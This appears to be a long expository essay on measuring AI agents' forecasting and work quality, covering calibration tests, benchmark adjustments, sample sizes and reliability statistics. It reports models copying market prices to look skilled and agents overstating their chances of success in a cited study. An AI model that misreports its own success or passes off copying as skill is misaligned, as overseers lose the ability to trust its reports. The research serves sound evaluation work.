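Agents A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B helps the firm choose which suppliers to back up. Suppose a late delivery costs €100,000 and a second source, which prevents the loss, costs €40,000. With A's forecasts, the expected loss is €30,000 for every supplier, so the firm buys no second sources and loses €3 million on the 30 late deliveries. With B's forecasts, it spends €1.6 million on second sources for the 40 risky suppliers and loses €600,000 on six late deliveries from the rest, for a total of €2.2 million.

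Agent C separates the suppliers exactly as well as B, but its probabilities are too extreme. It still gets a better Brier score than A. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns about this case, because anyone weighing a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right. If a second source costs €70,000, a firm relying on C would buy one for each of the 40 suppliers with a 90% forecast, although only 60% of them will be late. The firm's total cost would be €3.4 million, which is €400,000 more than if it bought none.

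The firm can use its records to correct C's forecasts. Once it knows that C's 90% forecasts come true about 60% of the time, it can read each one as 60%. It can't do anything similar for A, whose forecasts are all the same.

### Calibration without knowledge

Agent A needs to know only the overall rate of late deliveries. Foster and Hart (2023) give a starker example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

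A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even the overall rate. Foster and Vohra prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge of how the events arise can become calibrated on any sequence, provided it chooses its forecasts partly at random. This holds even if the events are picked in response to all earlier forecasts. Given enough events, the forecaster's calibration error falls below any chosen positive threshold, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

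The forecaster has to randomise. If Nature could predict the next forecast, it could make the supplier late whenever the forecast was below 50% and punctual otherwise, so every group of forecasts would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Randomising prevents this because Nature then knows the probability of each forecast but not which one the forecaster will make.

One way to build such a forecaster is to keep a tally for each possible forecast, such as 0%, 10% or 20%. The tally is the number of late deliveries that followed the forecast minus the number the forecast implied. It can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so there is always either a forecast with a tally of zero, which the agent can use, or a pair of neighbours, such as 30% and 40%, where the lower forecast has a positive tally and the higher one a negative tally. In the second case, the agent picks one of the pair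 at random, usually the one whose tally is closer to zero. A late delivery then moves the tally away from zero if the agent picked 30% and towards zero if it picked 40%, and a punctual delivery does the reverse. With the right odds, these effects nearly cancel on average whatever the supplier does. The agent learns nothing about suppliers this way, but in the long run the share of late deliveries after each frequently used forecast ends up within about one step of that forecast, and a finer scale makes the steps smaller.

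A more general argument treats forecasting as a two-player game against Nature, which chooses the probabilities of events. A forecaster who knew those probabilities could announce them and be calibrated. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that a single randomised strategy does about as well whatever probabilities Nature chooses. Sandroni (2003) showed that this argument extends beyond calibration to any test that reaches its verdict after a fixed number of events, provided that an expert who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass it, whatever they are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the true probabilities can pass it with the same high probability.

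Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) extended the result to tests with no fixed end, as long as the verdict at any time depends only on forecasts the expert has already made. The result need not hold if the test also uses what the expert would forecast after events that haven't happened yet. Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) surveys this literature, which he describes as "strategic hypothesis testing".

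### How far the theorems reach

The theorems cover only tests that an informed expert would pass whatever the truth is. Suppose the firm accepts an agent only if its Brier score is below 0.17 on a set of suppliers, 30% of whom deliver late. If every supplier had the same 30% chance of being late, a fully informed agent would forecast 30% every time, score about 0.21 and fail, so the theorems don't cover this test. The firm has no use for such an agent anyway, since a forecast that is the same for every supplier wouldn't help it choose. An uninformed agent has no guaranteed way to pass, because no method has an expected score below 0.21 when every supplier is equally likely to be late.

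This is the case for scoring discrimination as well as calibration. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which includes both. They also describe a procedure that removes another forecaster's calibration error as results come in while preserving that forecaster's discrimination, much as the firm did by hand for agent C. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the literature on pass-or-fail tests doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. In the supplier example, the benefit is €800,000, the difference between acting on A's forecasts and acting on B's.

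A firm can also compare several forecasters on the same events. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed number of events, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same. The test compares the probability each expert gave to what happened, which is equivalent to comparing their total logarithmic scores.

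Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a test called cross-calibration, which checks whether each expert is still calibrated once the tester takes the other experts' forecasts into account. Agent A fails it. A gave every supplier a 30% chance of being late, but only 10% of the 60 suppliers that B rated at 10% were late, compared with 60% of the other 40. B passes because A's forecasts never change and so add no information. An informed expert passes whatever its rivals do, while ignorant ones fail under all but a small set of possible truths, in a technical sense of "small". But the test can miss ignorance that all the forecasters share, which may be the case if both agents run on the same language model.

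The tester can also rule out some patterns of outcomes before the test begins. The theorems allow outcomes to follow any pattern, including one that depends on past forecasts, but suppliers are more regular than that. If the firm assumes that each class of supplier has a steady late rate, it can ask the agent to state those rates before any deliveries arrive. An agent that guesses will usually be wrong, and enough deliveries will reveal the error. If the assumption is false, however, the test may reject a well-informed agent.

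To use the strategies in the theorems, an agent must also know the test and forecast a long run of events. In the basic form of these strategies, it must also learn each outcome before making the next forecast, but the supplier agent's outcomes take six months. A firm is much more likely to meet an agent like A, which has picked up the usual late rate for an industry and repeats it. The firm can't tell that agent from an informed one by calibration alone either.

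### When some tasks are easier

Suppose another agent handles only suppliers in a stable industry where 5% are late. If it says 5% every time, its Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. That looks much better than agent B's 0.15, even though this agent can't tell which suppliers are more likely to be late. Human forecasters who choose their own questions can benefit in the same way. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* corrects for this by taking each forecaster's score on a question, subtracting the average score of everyone who answered it, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores.

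A firm with one agent can compare the agent's score with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the score from always giving the industry's usual late rate. The skill score is the percentage by which the agent's score is lower than the baseline. It is 0 for the agent with the easy suppliers and 1 − 0.15/0.21, or 29%, for B.

Difficulty also changes over time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) observes that the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours ahead. It uses the prediction market's current price as the baseline and excludes forecasts from the last three hours. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) similarly compares each forecast with the crowd's median at the time of the forecast. In the supplier example, the firm shouldn't compare forecasts made six months before the delivery date with forecasts made the week before.

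The most reliable way to compare two agents is to give them the same tasks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance in its tests of forecasting agents. Murphy's agent scored 73.3 on a 100-point scale across two batches of questions, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 but answered only one of the batches. On that batch, Murphy's agent scored 71.9, so half of the 2.8-point gap came from the difference in questions. The remaining 1.4 points could easily have been chance.

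Shared tasks also work for recommendations, which have no late rate to use as a baseline. A human buyer and the agent can assess the same suppliers, and the expert can grade both assessments without knowing who wrote which, though this doubles her reading.

Agents that have done different tasks can still be comparable if others link them. Suppose agent X beats agent Z by 0.02 Brier points on one batch, and Z beats agent Y by 0.03 on another. If these gaps would be the same on any batch, X is 0.05 better than Y, even though X and Y never shared a task. Statistical models do this for many agents at once. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each student together with the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form,

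probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In a basic item response theory (IRT) model, a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher succeeds 73% of the time. A forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events she chose, so *An IRT forecasting model* adapts the idea to probability forecasts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar model that jointly estimates the capability of AI models and the difficulty of the benchmarks used to test them.

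None of these models can separate an agent's skill from the difficulty of its tasks unless the agents' tasks overlap, either directly or through other agents. If one agent has only assessed European metal suppliers and another only Asian chip makers, and nobody has assessed some of both, we can't tell from the data whether the better score came from a better agent or easier suppliers.

### ForecastBench's adjustment

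ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasting, has to solve this problem in public. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half that a program generates from sources such as economic data. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that ordinary Brier scores worked while everyone answered the same questions but became unfair once newer models were answering newer questions. They now use

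adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the market's own Brier score. For the generated questions, the designers fit a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, the market price implies 5%, and the event doesn't happen. Her Brier score is 0.01 and the market's is 0.0025. Another forecaster gives a different event 60%, the market price implies 50%, and the event happens. His Brier score is 0.16 and the market's is 0.25. Her raw score is far better than his, but she did slightly worse than the market and he did clearly better. The market's score serves as the measure of difficulty, and subtracting it leaves the scoring rule proper because neither forecaster can influence it by changing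 a forecast.

The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. The adjustment is probably worth having, but a firm that copied the method would also inherit some weaknesses.

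Forecasters being compared may have few or no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, so its position relative to them depended entirely on comparisons through other models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises the same objection, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in how they compare with AI models.

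The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's gap to the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score is 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. A forecaster with mostly hard questions can therefore look better than she is. The effect on the superforecasters' score was negligible because their mix of questions happened not to favour them.

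Models can also copy the baseline. Many entrants see a market price in their instructions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculates that repeating the price would have earned 70.93 out of 100 on market questions in August 2026. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so most of what looked like skill came from the price. The supplier firm could also mistake copying for skill if its agent reads the existing risk rating in each supplier's file. The agent should get credit only for beating that rating.

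The 100-point scale is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √average Brier score), which Kučinskas and colleagues introduced because squared probabilities are hard to interpret. They wrote that the index was strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that for a single forecast it measures the plain distance from the outcome, so it rewards exaggeration in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed and published a correction. The problem fades as the number of forecasts grows, and the index still ranks forecasters correctly when they have answered the same questions.

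The index can also shift when nobody's forecasts have changed. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and their adjusted advantage over the market has stayed at 0.0173 Brier points. Yet their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because harder questions had entered the pool and raised the average difficulty in the formula. A firm tracking an agent over several years would do better to record the agent's difference from its baseline.

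### Whether agents know when they have succeeded

An agent can also estimate the probability that its own work is good, for example that the expert would find a recommendation sound. The firm can score these estimates like any other forecast. If they were accurate, it could concentrate on checking the work to which the agent gave low probabilities.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of substantial software problems with automatic tests. Three models attempted the tasks, and another copy of each model estimated the probability of success, either from the problem alone or after seeing the finished solution. In one version, the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before answering. It could read files but couldn't run the tests.

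The table gives each average estimate, followed by AUROC, a measure of discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing at random would give 0.5.

| Model | Actually solved | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
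| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average in the table is too high by at least 20 percentage points. The Brier scores for the estimates made after the work were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. If each model had always stated its actual success rate, the scores would have been about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

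Seeing the finished solution didn't help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the model put its chance of success at 45% beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

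Looking for bugs lowered the estimates but didn't always improve discrimination. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for solved and failed tasks. A simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates improved calibration, cutting the average gap between stated and actual success from 0.30 to 0.01. But the corrected estimates were no better at separating good work from bad, which made the model close to agent A. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed tasks, though the difference could have been due to chance.

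During the work, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell in 97% of attempts, by similar amounts in those that succeeded and those that failed. A firm that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped nearly every attempt.

The study is small. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, and the differences in discrimination between methods are not statistically significant. The overconfidence is still too large for chance to explain, and Kaddour and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Barkan and co-authors that also found overconfidence in every model tested. But the models Kaddour and colleagues tested are older than those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with the NeurIPS papers, and writing software with automatic tests is very different from recommending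 suppliers. Newer models may be better calibrated, though their calibration may be worse on work where success is a matter of judgment.

Asking an agent whether it succeeded may not be the best way to find out. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from a model's internal activity while it worked on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. Their predictors consistently did better than ones based on the model's output. The study used fairly small models whose internals anyone can inspect, but a firm that rents its agent from a vendor usually doesn't have that access.

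Stated confidence can also get a good discrimination score from differences in task difficulty alone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore tries to separate genuine foresight from the effects of task difficulty and of how far the work has progressed. Suppose an agent does 50 easy tasks, of which 45 succeed, and 50 hard ones, of which 10 succeed. If it states 90% for every easy task and 20% for every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of about 0.85. Within each group, its AUROC is 0.5. The firm could use the agent's stated confidence to decide to check the hard tasks first, but not to work out which five easy tasks had failed.

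## How many scored tasks are needed

The purchasing expert can grade about 40 assessments a month. Whether that is enough depends on what the firm wants to learn. Showing that the agent's error rate is below 1% takes a few hundred grades, while showing that one agent is slightly better than another can take thousands. The number needed to rank several agents depends on how much they differ.

### Showing that errors are rare enough

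Suppose the firm will rely on the agent's recommendations if no more than 1% of them are unsound. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent of each other, the chance of n sound recommendations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without an error, so 100 clean tasks don't rule it out. The usual standard is a run so long that such an agent would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

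n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Rounded up, this is 299 clean tasks for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. For low limits, the number is close to 3 divided by p. The expert would need seven and a half months to score the 299 tasks and more than six years to score the 2,995.

Solving the same equation for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the upper confidence bound. This is the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. GitLab, a software company, points out in a guide to piloting AI agents that 20 successes in 20 attempts leave an error rate of almost 14% possible. A clean month of 40 assessments would leave 7% possible. (The 95% describes how often the method works. The probability that this particular agent is below the limit also depends on what the firm had reason to believe beforehand.)

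If the agent makes some errors, the firm has to add up the chances of seeing that many or fewer. For a limit of 1%, the requirements are:

| Errors in the record | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The original sample had two unsound recommendations out of 40, which gives an upper bound of about 15%. So as many as 54 of the 360 assessments the expert didn't read could be unsound, three times the best estimate.

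The table works only if the firm chooses its row in advance. Suppose it plans to grade 299 tasks, finds an error, extends the test to 473, finds another and extends it to 628. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing under any one row, but about a 9% chance of passing under at least one of the three, and each further extension raises it. If the firm instead restarts the count from zero after every error, it will eventually pass almost any agent.

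### Stopping early

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets the firm look at the results after every task. The firm first picks an error rate it would be happy with, such as 2%, and one it would consider too high, such as 10%. It also decides how often it can tolerate each kind of wrong decision, say 5% of the time. It then keeps a tally:

1. Start at zero and grade one randomly chosen task.
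2. If the output is sound, add ln(0.98/0.90), which is about 0.085. If it is unsound, add ln(0.02/0.10), which is about −1.609.
3. Accept the agent if the tally reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944. Reject it if the tally falls to −2.944. Otherwise, grade another task.

The tally measures how much better a 2% error rate explains the results than a 10% one. An agent with no errors passes after 35 tasks, and each error adds about 19 to the number of correct tasks needed to pass. Two errors in the first five tasks are enough to reject an agent.

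A fixed-length test with the same protection would need 89 tasks and accept up to four errors. Wald's test takes about 55 tasks on average if the agent's true error rate is 2%, and about 38 if it is 10%. At the 2% rate, this saves the expert about 136 hours. The test takes longer if the true rate is near 5%, because errors and successes roughly cancel in the tally, and it may run past 89 tasks.

The test suits expert verdicts, which the firm can collect one at a time, but is much less useful for delivery outcomes, which take six months to arrive.

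### Choosing between two agents

Suppose a firm's current agent gives sound recommendations 90% of the time, and a vendor offers a second agent that does so 92% of the time. If the firm has to estimate these rates by grading 40 recommendations from each agent, the worse agent will score higher about three times in ten.

To plan a better comparison, the firm needs two standards. Significance of 5% means that if the agents were equally good, the firm would wrongly announce a difference only 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the difference is real, the firm has an 80% chance of detecting it. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks for each agent is then about

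n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For 92% and 90%, n is about 3,200. The expert would have to grade 6,400 recommendations, which would take her more than 13 years. The gap matters so much because n depends on its square. Telling 90% from 80% takes only about 200 tasks for each agent.

The firm can often reduce the number by giving both agents the same suppliers. If both recommendations for a supplier are sound, or both are unsound, that supplier tells the firm nothing about which agent is better. Only the disagreements count. Let d be the share of suppliers for which exactly one agent is right, and g the gap between the agents' success rates. The number of shared suppliers is

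n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

If only the better agent is right for 4% of suppliers and only the worse one is right for 2%, d is 6% and n is about 1,170. The expert reads two recommendations for each supplier, so she grades 2,340 recommendations instead of 6,400. If the worse agent is never right when the better one is wrong, d is only 2% and 385 suppliers are enough. But if the agents' errors are unrelated, d is 16.4% and the firm again needs 3,200 suppliers. Two agents built on similar models will probably make many of the same mistakes, so comparing them takes fewer suppliers.

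Even 1,170 suppliers is a lot of work for a difference of two percentage points. If the agents cost the same and switching is easy, the firm may as well pick the one with the better record so far, since it has to use one of them. The full test makes sense when switching is expensive or when someone wants to claim publicly that one agent is better.

### Ranking many agents

A firm with twenty agents would need many separate comparisons to put them in order. A simpler approach is to ask how much of the spread in their scores is real. The reliability of a record is

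reliability = between-agent variance / (between-agent variance + within-agent variance / n)

The between-agent variance measures how much the agents' true success rates differ. The within-agent variance measures how much chance affects the result of a single graded task, and n is the number of tasks each agent has done. A reliability of 0 means the differences between scores are due entirely to chance, and 1 means they are due entirely to differences in the agents' true success rates.

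Suppose the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around an average of 90%. The between-agent variance is 0.03², or 0.0009, and the within-agent variance is about 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The reliability is then 0.29 with the expert's 40 tasks per agent, 0.5 with 100, 0.8 with 400, and 0.9 with 900.

Reliability also shows how far to discount a good score. If one of these agents gets 96% on 100 tasks, the best estimate of its true rate is 93%, halfway back to the average of 90%. If it gets 96% on 900 tasks, the best estimate is 95.4%. A firm that always promotes the top-scoring agent should expect its later scores to be a little lower.

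### Physician report cards

American health plans faced this problem when they began scoring individual doctors in the 1990s and sometimes ended their contracts over the results. *The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) examined the care 232 physicians gave to 3,642 patients with type 2 diabetes. The physicians worked at a large health maintenance organisation (HMO), a city teaching clinic and a group of private practices. The study covered hospital stays, clinic visits, laboratory costs and blood sugar control, and adjusted for patients' age, income, health and other characteristics.

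After these adjustments, differences between physicians explained at most 4% of the variation in any of the four measures. The rest came from chance and from differences between patients that the data didn't capture. The typical physician's record had a reliability of about 0.4 at best. Reaching 0.8, which many people treat as the minimum for decisions about individuals, would take more than 100 diabetic patients per physician. Of the HMO's more than 250 primary care physicians, half had 29 diabetic patients or fewer, and none had more than 85.

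The usual scoring method therefore exaggerated how different the physicians were. On the raw scores, the HMO could have saved $113 a year per diabetic patient if physicians at the 90th percentile of laboratory costs had practised like those at the 10th. After correcting for reliability, Hofer and colleagues put the saving at about $40. Physicians with the worst blood sugar results in 1991 also moved closer to the average in 1992, even when their patient lists stayed the same.

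The study covered only three sites and one disease, though diabetes is a favourable case because it is common. More specific measures can be more reliable. In an earlier study that Hofer and colleagues cite, the practitioner accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how well patients were managed on digoxin, a heart drug. But performance on one guideline had almost no correlation with performance on the others, so an overall quality score would have hidden the differences between practitioners.

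The US Congress's audit office reported that some purchasers of health care got around the small samples by scoring groups of physicians instead of individuals (GAO, 1999). A group has a longer record, but a patient still has to see one doctor in it. A firm that combined the records of several AI agents would have the same problem. But an agent can do 400 tasks in a month, far more than the number of diabetic patients a physician has, so the shortage is of graded tasks rather than tasks.

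### When one model repeats one mistake

All these calculations assume that the agent's errors on different tasks are independent, but a model doing hundreds of similar tasks can make the same mistake every time. If the agent misreads a kind of lease that is common in Polish accounts, it may underestimate the debts of every Polish supplier that has one. In a department of ten human buyers, at least one would probably read the lease correctly.

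Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If the tasks come in clusters of equal size m, it is

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two tasks in the same cluster. It is 0 if errors within a cluster are unrelated and 1 if the whole cluster is always right or wrong together. With 250 tasks in clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the effective sample size is about 68. A clean record of 250 independent tasks would put the upper bound at 1.2%. With 68, it is about 4.3%. If ρ were 1, the 250 tasks would be worth only 25.

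The correction matters for predicting future work. The expert can estimate this month's error rate from a simple random sample of the month's 400 assessments about as precisely as the ordinary formulas suggest, even if the errors are clustered. But next month may bring a different mix of suppliers and a new kind of lease. To prepare for that, she needs to see many different kinds of case, so reading ten similar assessments is a poor use of 40 hours.

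In an invented pilot in GitLab's guide, an agent tries to repair 30 software incidents three times each and never breaks a control rule. The guide treats the 90 runs as evidence that the true violation rate is below about 3%. If the three attempts at each incident always went the same way, the pilot would have only 30 independent tests, and a rate of 9.5% would still be possible. Repeating a task shows how consistent the agent is on it, but is a poor substitute for testing the agent on a new task.

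The main difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which tasks to group together. Grouping suppliers by country would reveal the lease problem, but another mistake might affect all suppliers whose reports are scanned images. The firm can try several groupings and check whether errors cluster in any of them, but two errors in 40 are too few to show much of a pattern.

Using a second model helps less than one might hope. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Combining versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently. This was partly because the teams made similar mistakes. Some inputs were also harder than others, so when one version failed, the other was more likely to fail too, even if the teams had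 shared nothing.

For example, suppose one supplier in ten is hard, and two agents each err on 5% of easy suppliers and 55% of hard ones. Each agent's overall error rate is 10%. If their errors are independent within each group, both agents will err on 3.25% of suppliers, mostly hard ones. That figure would be 1% if their errors were independent across all suppliers.

### Using what the firm already knows

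A firm rarely starts out knowing nothing. Bayesian statistics represents its earlier knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible error rates, and updates these as results come in. One convenient kind of prior works like a stock of imaginary clean tasks. If the prior is worth b clean tasks and the agent then completes n real ones without an error, the probability that its error rate is above 1% is

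0.99^(b + n)

With b = 200, the firm needs only 99 real tasks to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%. But under this prior, the firm was already 87% sure before it graded anything, and it put the probability of a rate above 5% at less than 1 in 28,000. If a new agent has a serious defect that earlier ones lacked, the prior is badly wrong, and 99 tasks may be too few for the firm to notice.

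Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging whether past successes justify that sort of confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a vendor's last five agents all met the 1% limit, the chance that the sixth will is 6/7, or 86%, which is close to what the prior above assumed. The formula treats all the projects as equally likely to succeed, which Littlewood and Strigini think is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from its predecessors in ways that matter. The formula also doesn't estimate how bad the sixth agent would be if it missed the limit.

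Partial pooling applies a similar idea to task families, sets of tasks that the firm treats as alike enough to share one record. The firm could give each family its own error rate, but then a family with few tasks would have a very uncertain one. It could also use one rate for everything and miss real differences. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × the family's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate of all families

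The weight w is the reliability from the ranking formula, with families in place of agents. Suppose the families' true error rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the agent has assessed 25 chip makers and got five wrong, or 20%. The weight is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.09/25), which is 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 12%. Its typical error is about 2.7 points, compared with 6 points using the 25 tasks alone. Pooling improves the estimate as much as grading the agent's assessments of another 100 chip makers would.

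That information comes from assuming that nothing sets chip makers apart except what the record shows. If the agent is wrong about a quarter of them, pooling greatly understates the problem. The firm also has to estimate how widely the families vary. In GitLab's invented pilot, human reviewers accepted 27 of 30 repairs for configuration errors, 22 of 30 for unreliable tests and 15 of 30 for permission problems. Those rates are so far apart that pooling would raise the last one only from 50% to about 53%, but three families are very few for estimating a spread. Only experiments can show whether an AI agent's task families are alike enough for pooling.

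### Failures too rare to count

The firm may care most about a mistake that would stop the whole factory. If it wants to be 95% sure that fewer than one assessment in 10,000 contains such a mistake, the expert must score 29,956 assessments and find none. At 40 a month, that would take 62 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

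Littlewood and Strigini found that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a prediction about roughly the next thousand, but aircraft makers needed to make claims about a billion. Strong prior beliefs can't honestly fill such a gap. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours can't conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours without essentially believing it before the test begins.

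Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough either, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and the rare ones remain. In the testing of one command and control system, it took nearly 12 times as much total testing to make the average time to failure about 3.7 times as long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another program's failure data and found that the last bug that had to be fixed to make the program reliable enough for flight would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run without failures after the repair can rule this out. The same applies to an AI agent that its vendor updates every few months.

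In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the doubt was now whether the test oracle, which decides if each output is correct, could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For the supplier agent, the oracle is the expert. The firm could generate a million simulated suppliers overnight, but she would still need four hours to grade each recommendation.

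### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these limits because human drivers provide a benchmark and every crash is visible. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how many miles the cars would need to drive to show that they match or beat the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the record should show, at 95% confidence | Miles for injuries | Miles for deaths |
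|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 3.9 million | 275 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 125 million | 8.8 billion |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 161 million | 11 billion |

The first row uses the zero-error formula. The last row requires 80% power and uses

miles = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

where H is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. About 5 billion miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in deaths half the time, and 11 billion would detect it four times in five. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before release by test driving alone.

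They also treated each mile as though nobody knew anything about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a system safety mailing list, describes a reanalysis that includes the confidence a developer could have in the car before it reaches the road. Strong claims were still hard to prove, and the final confidence depended heavily on the initial confidence.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports on its *Safety Impact* page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for an average human driver in the same areas. That implies about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a difference too large for chance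 to plausibly explain.

The figure for human drivers is more open to argument. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the second adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The company calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes enough detail for others to repeat the analysis. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record is therefore weak evidence about country roads, however many city miles it contains.

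For crashes that cause serious injury or death, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or about three crashes where it would expect 58. This is strong evidence for the five areas together, but much weaker for some of them separately. Waymo calculated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes in the 5.4 million miles it drove in Atlanta. Such a driver would have a 30% chance of having none, so even a perfect record there would have been weak evidence.

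That measure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show whether deaths alone have fallen. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. One death would raise it to about 1.75. The national rate also includes motorways and motorcycles, so it isn't the right benchmark for a city taxi. A lower benchmark would require more miles.

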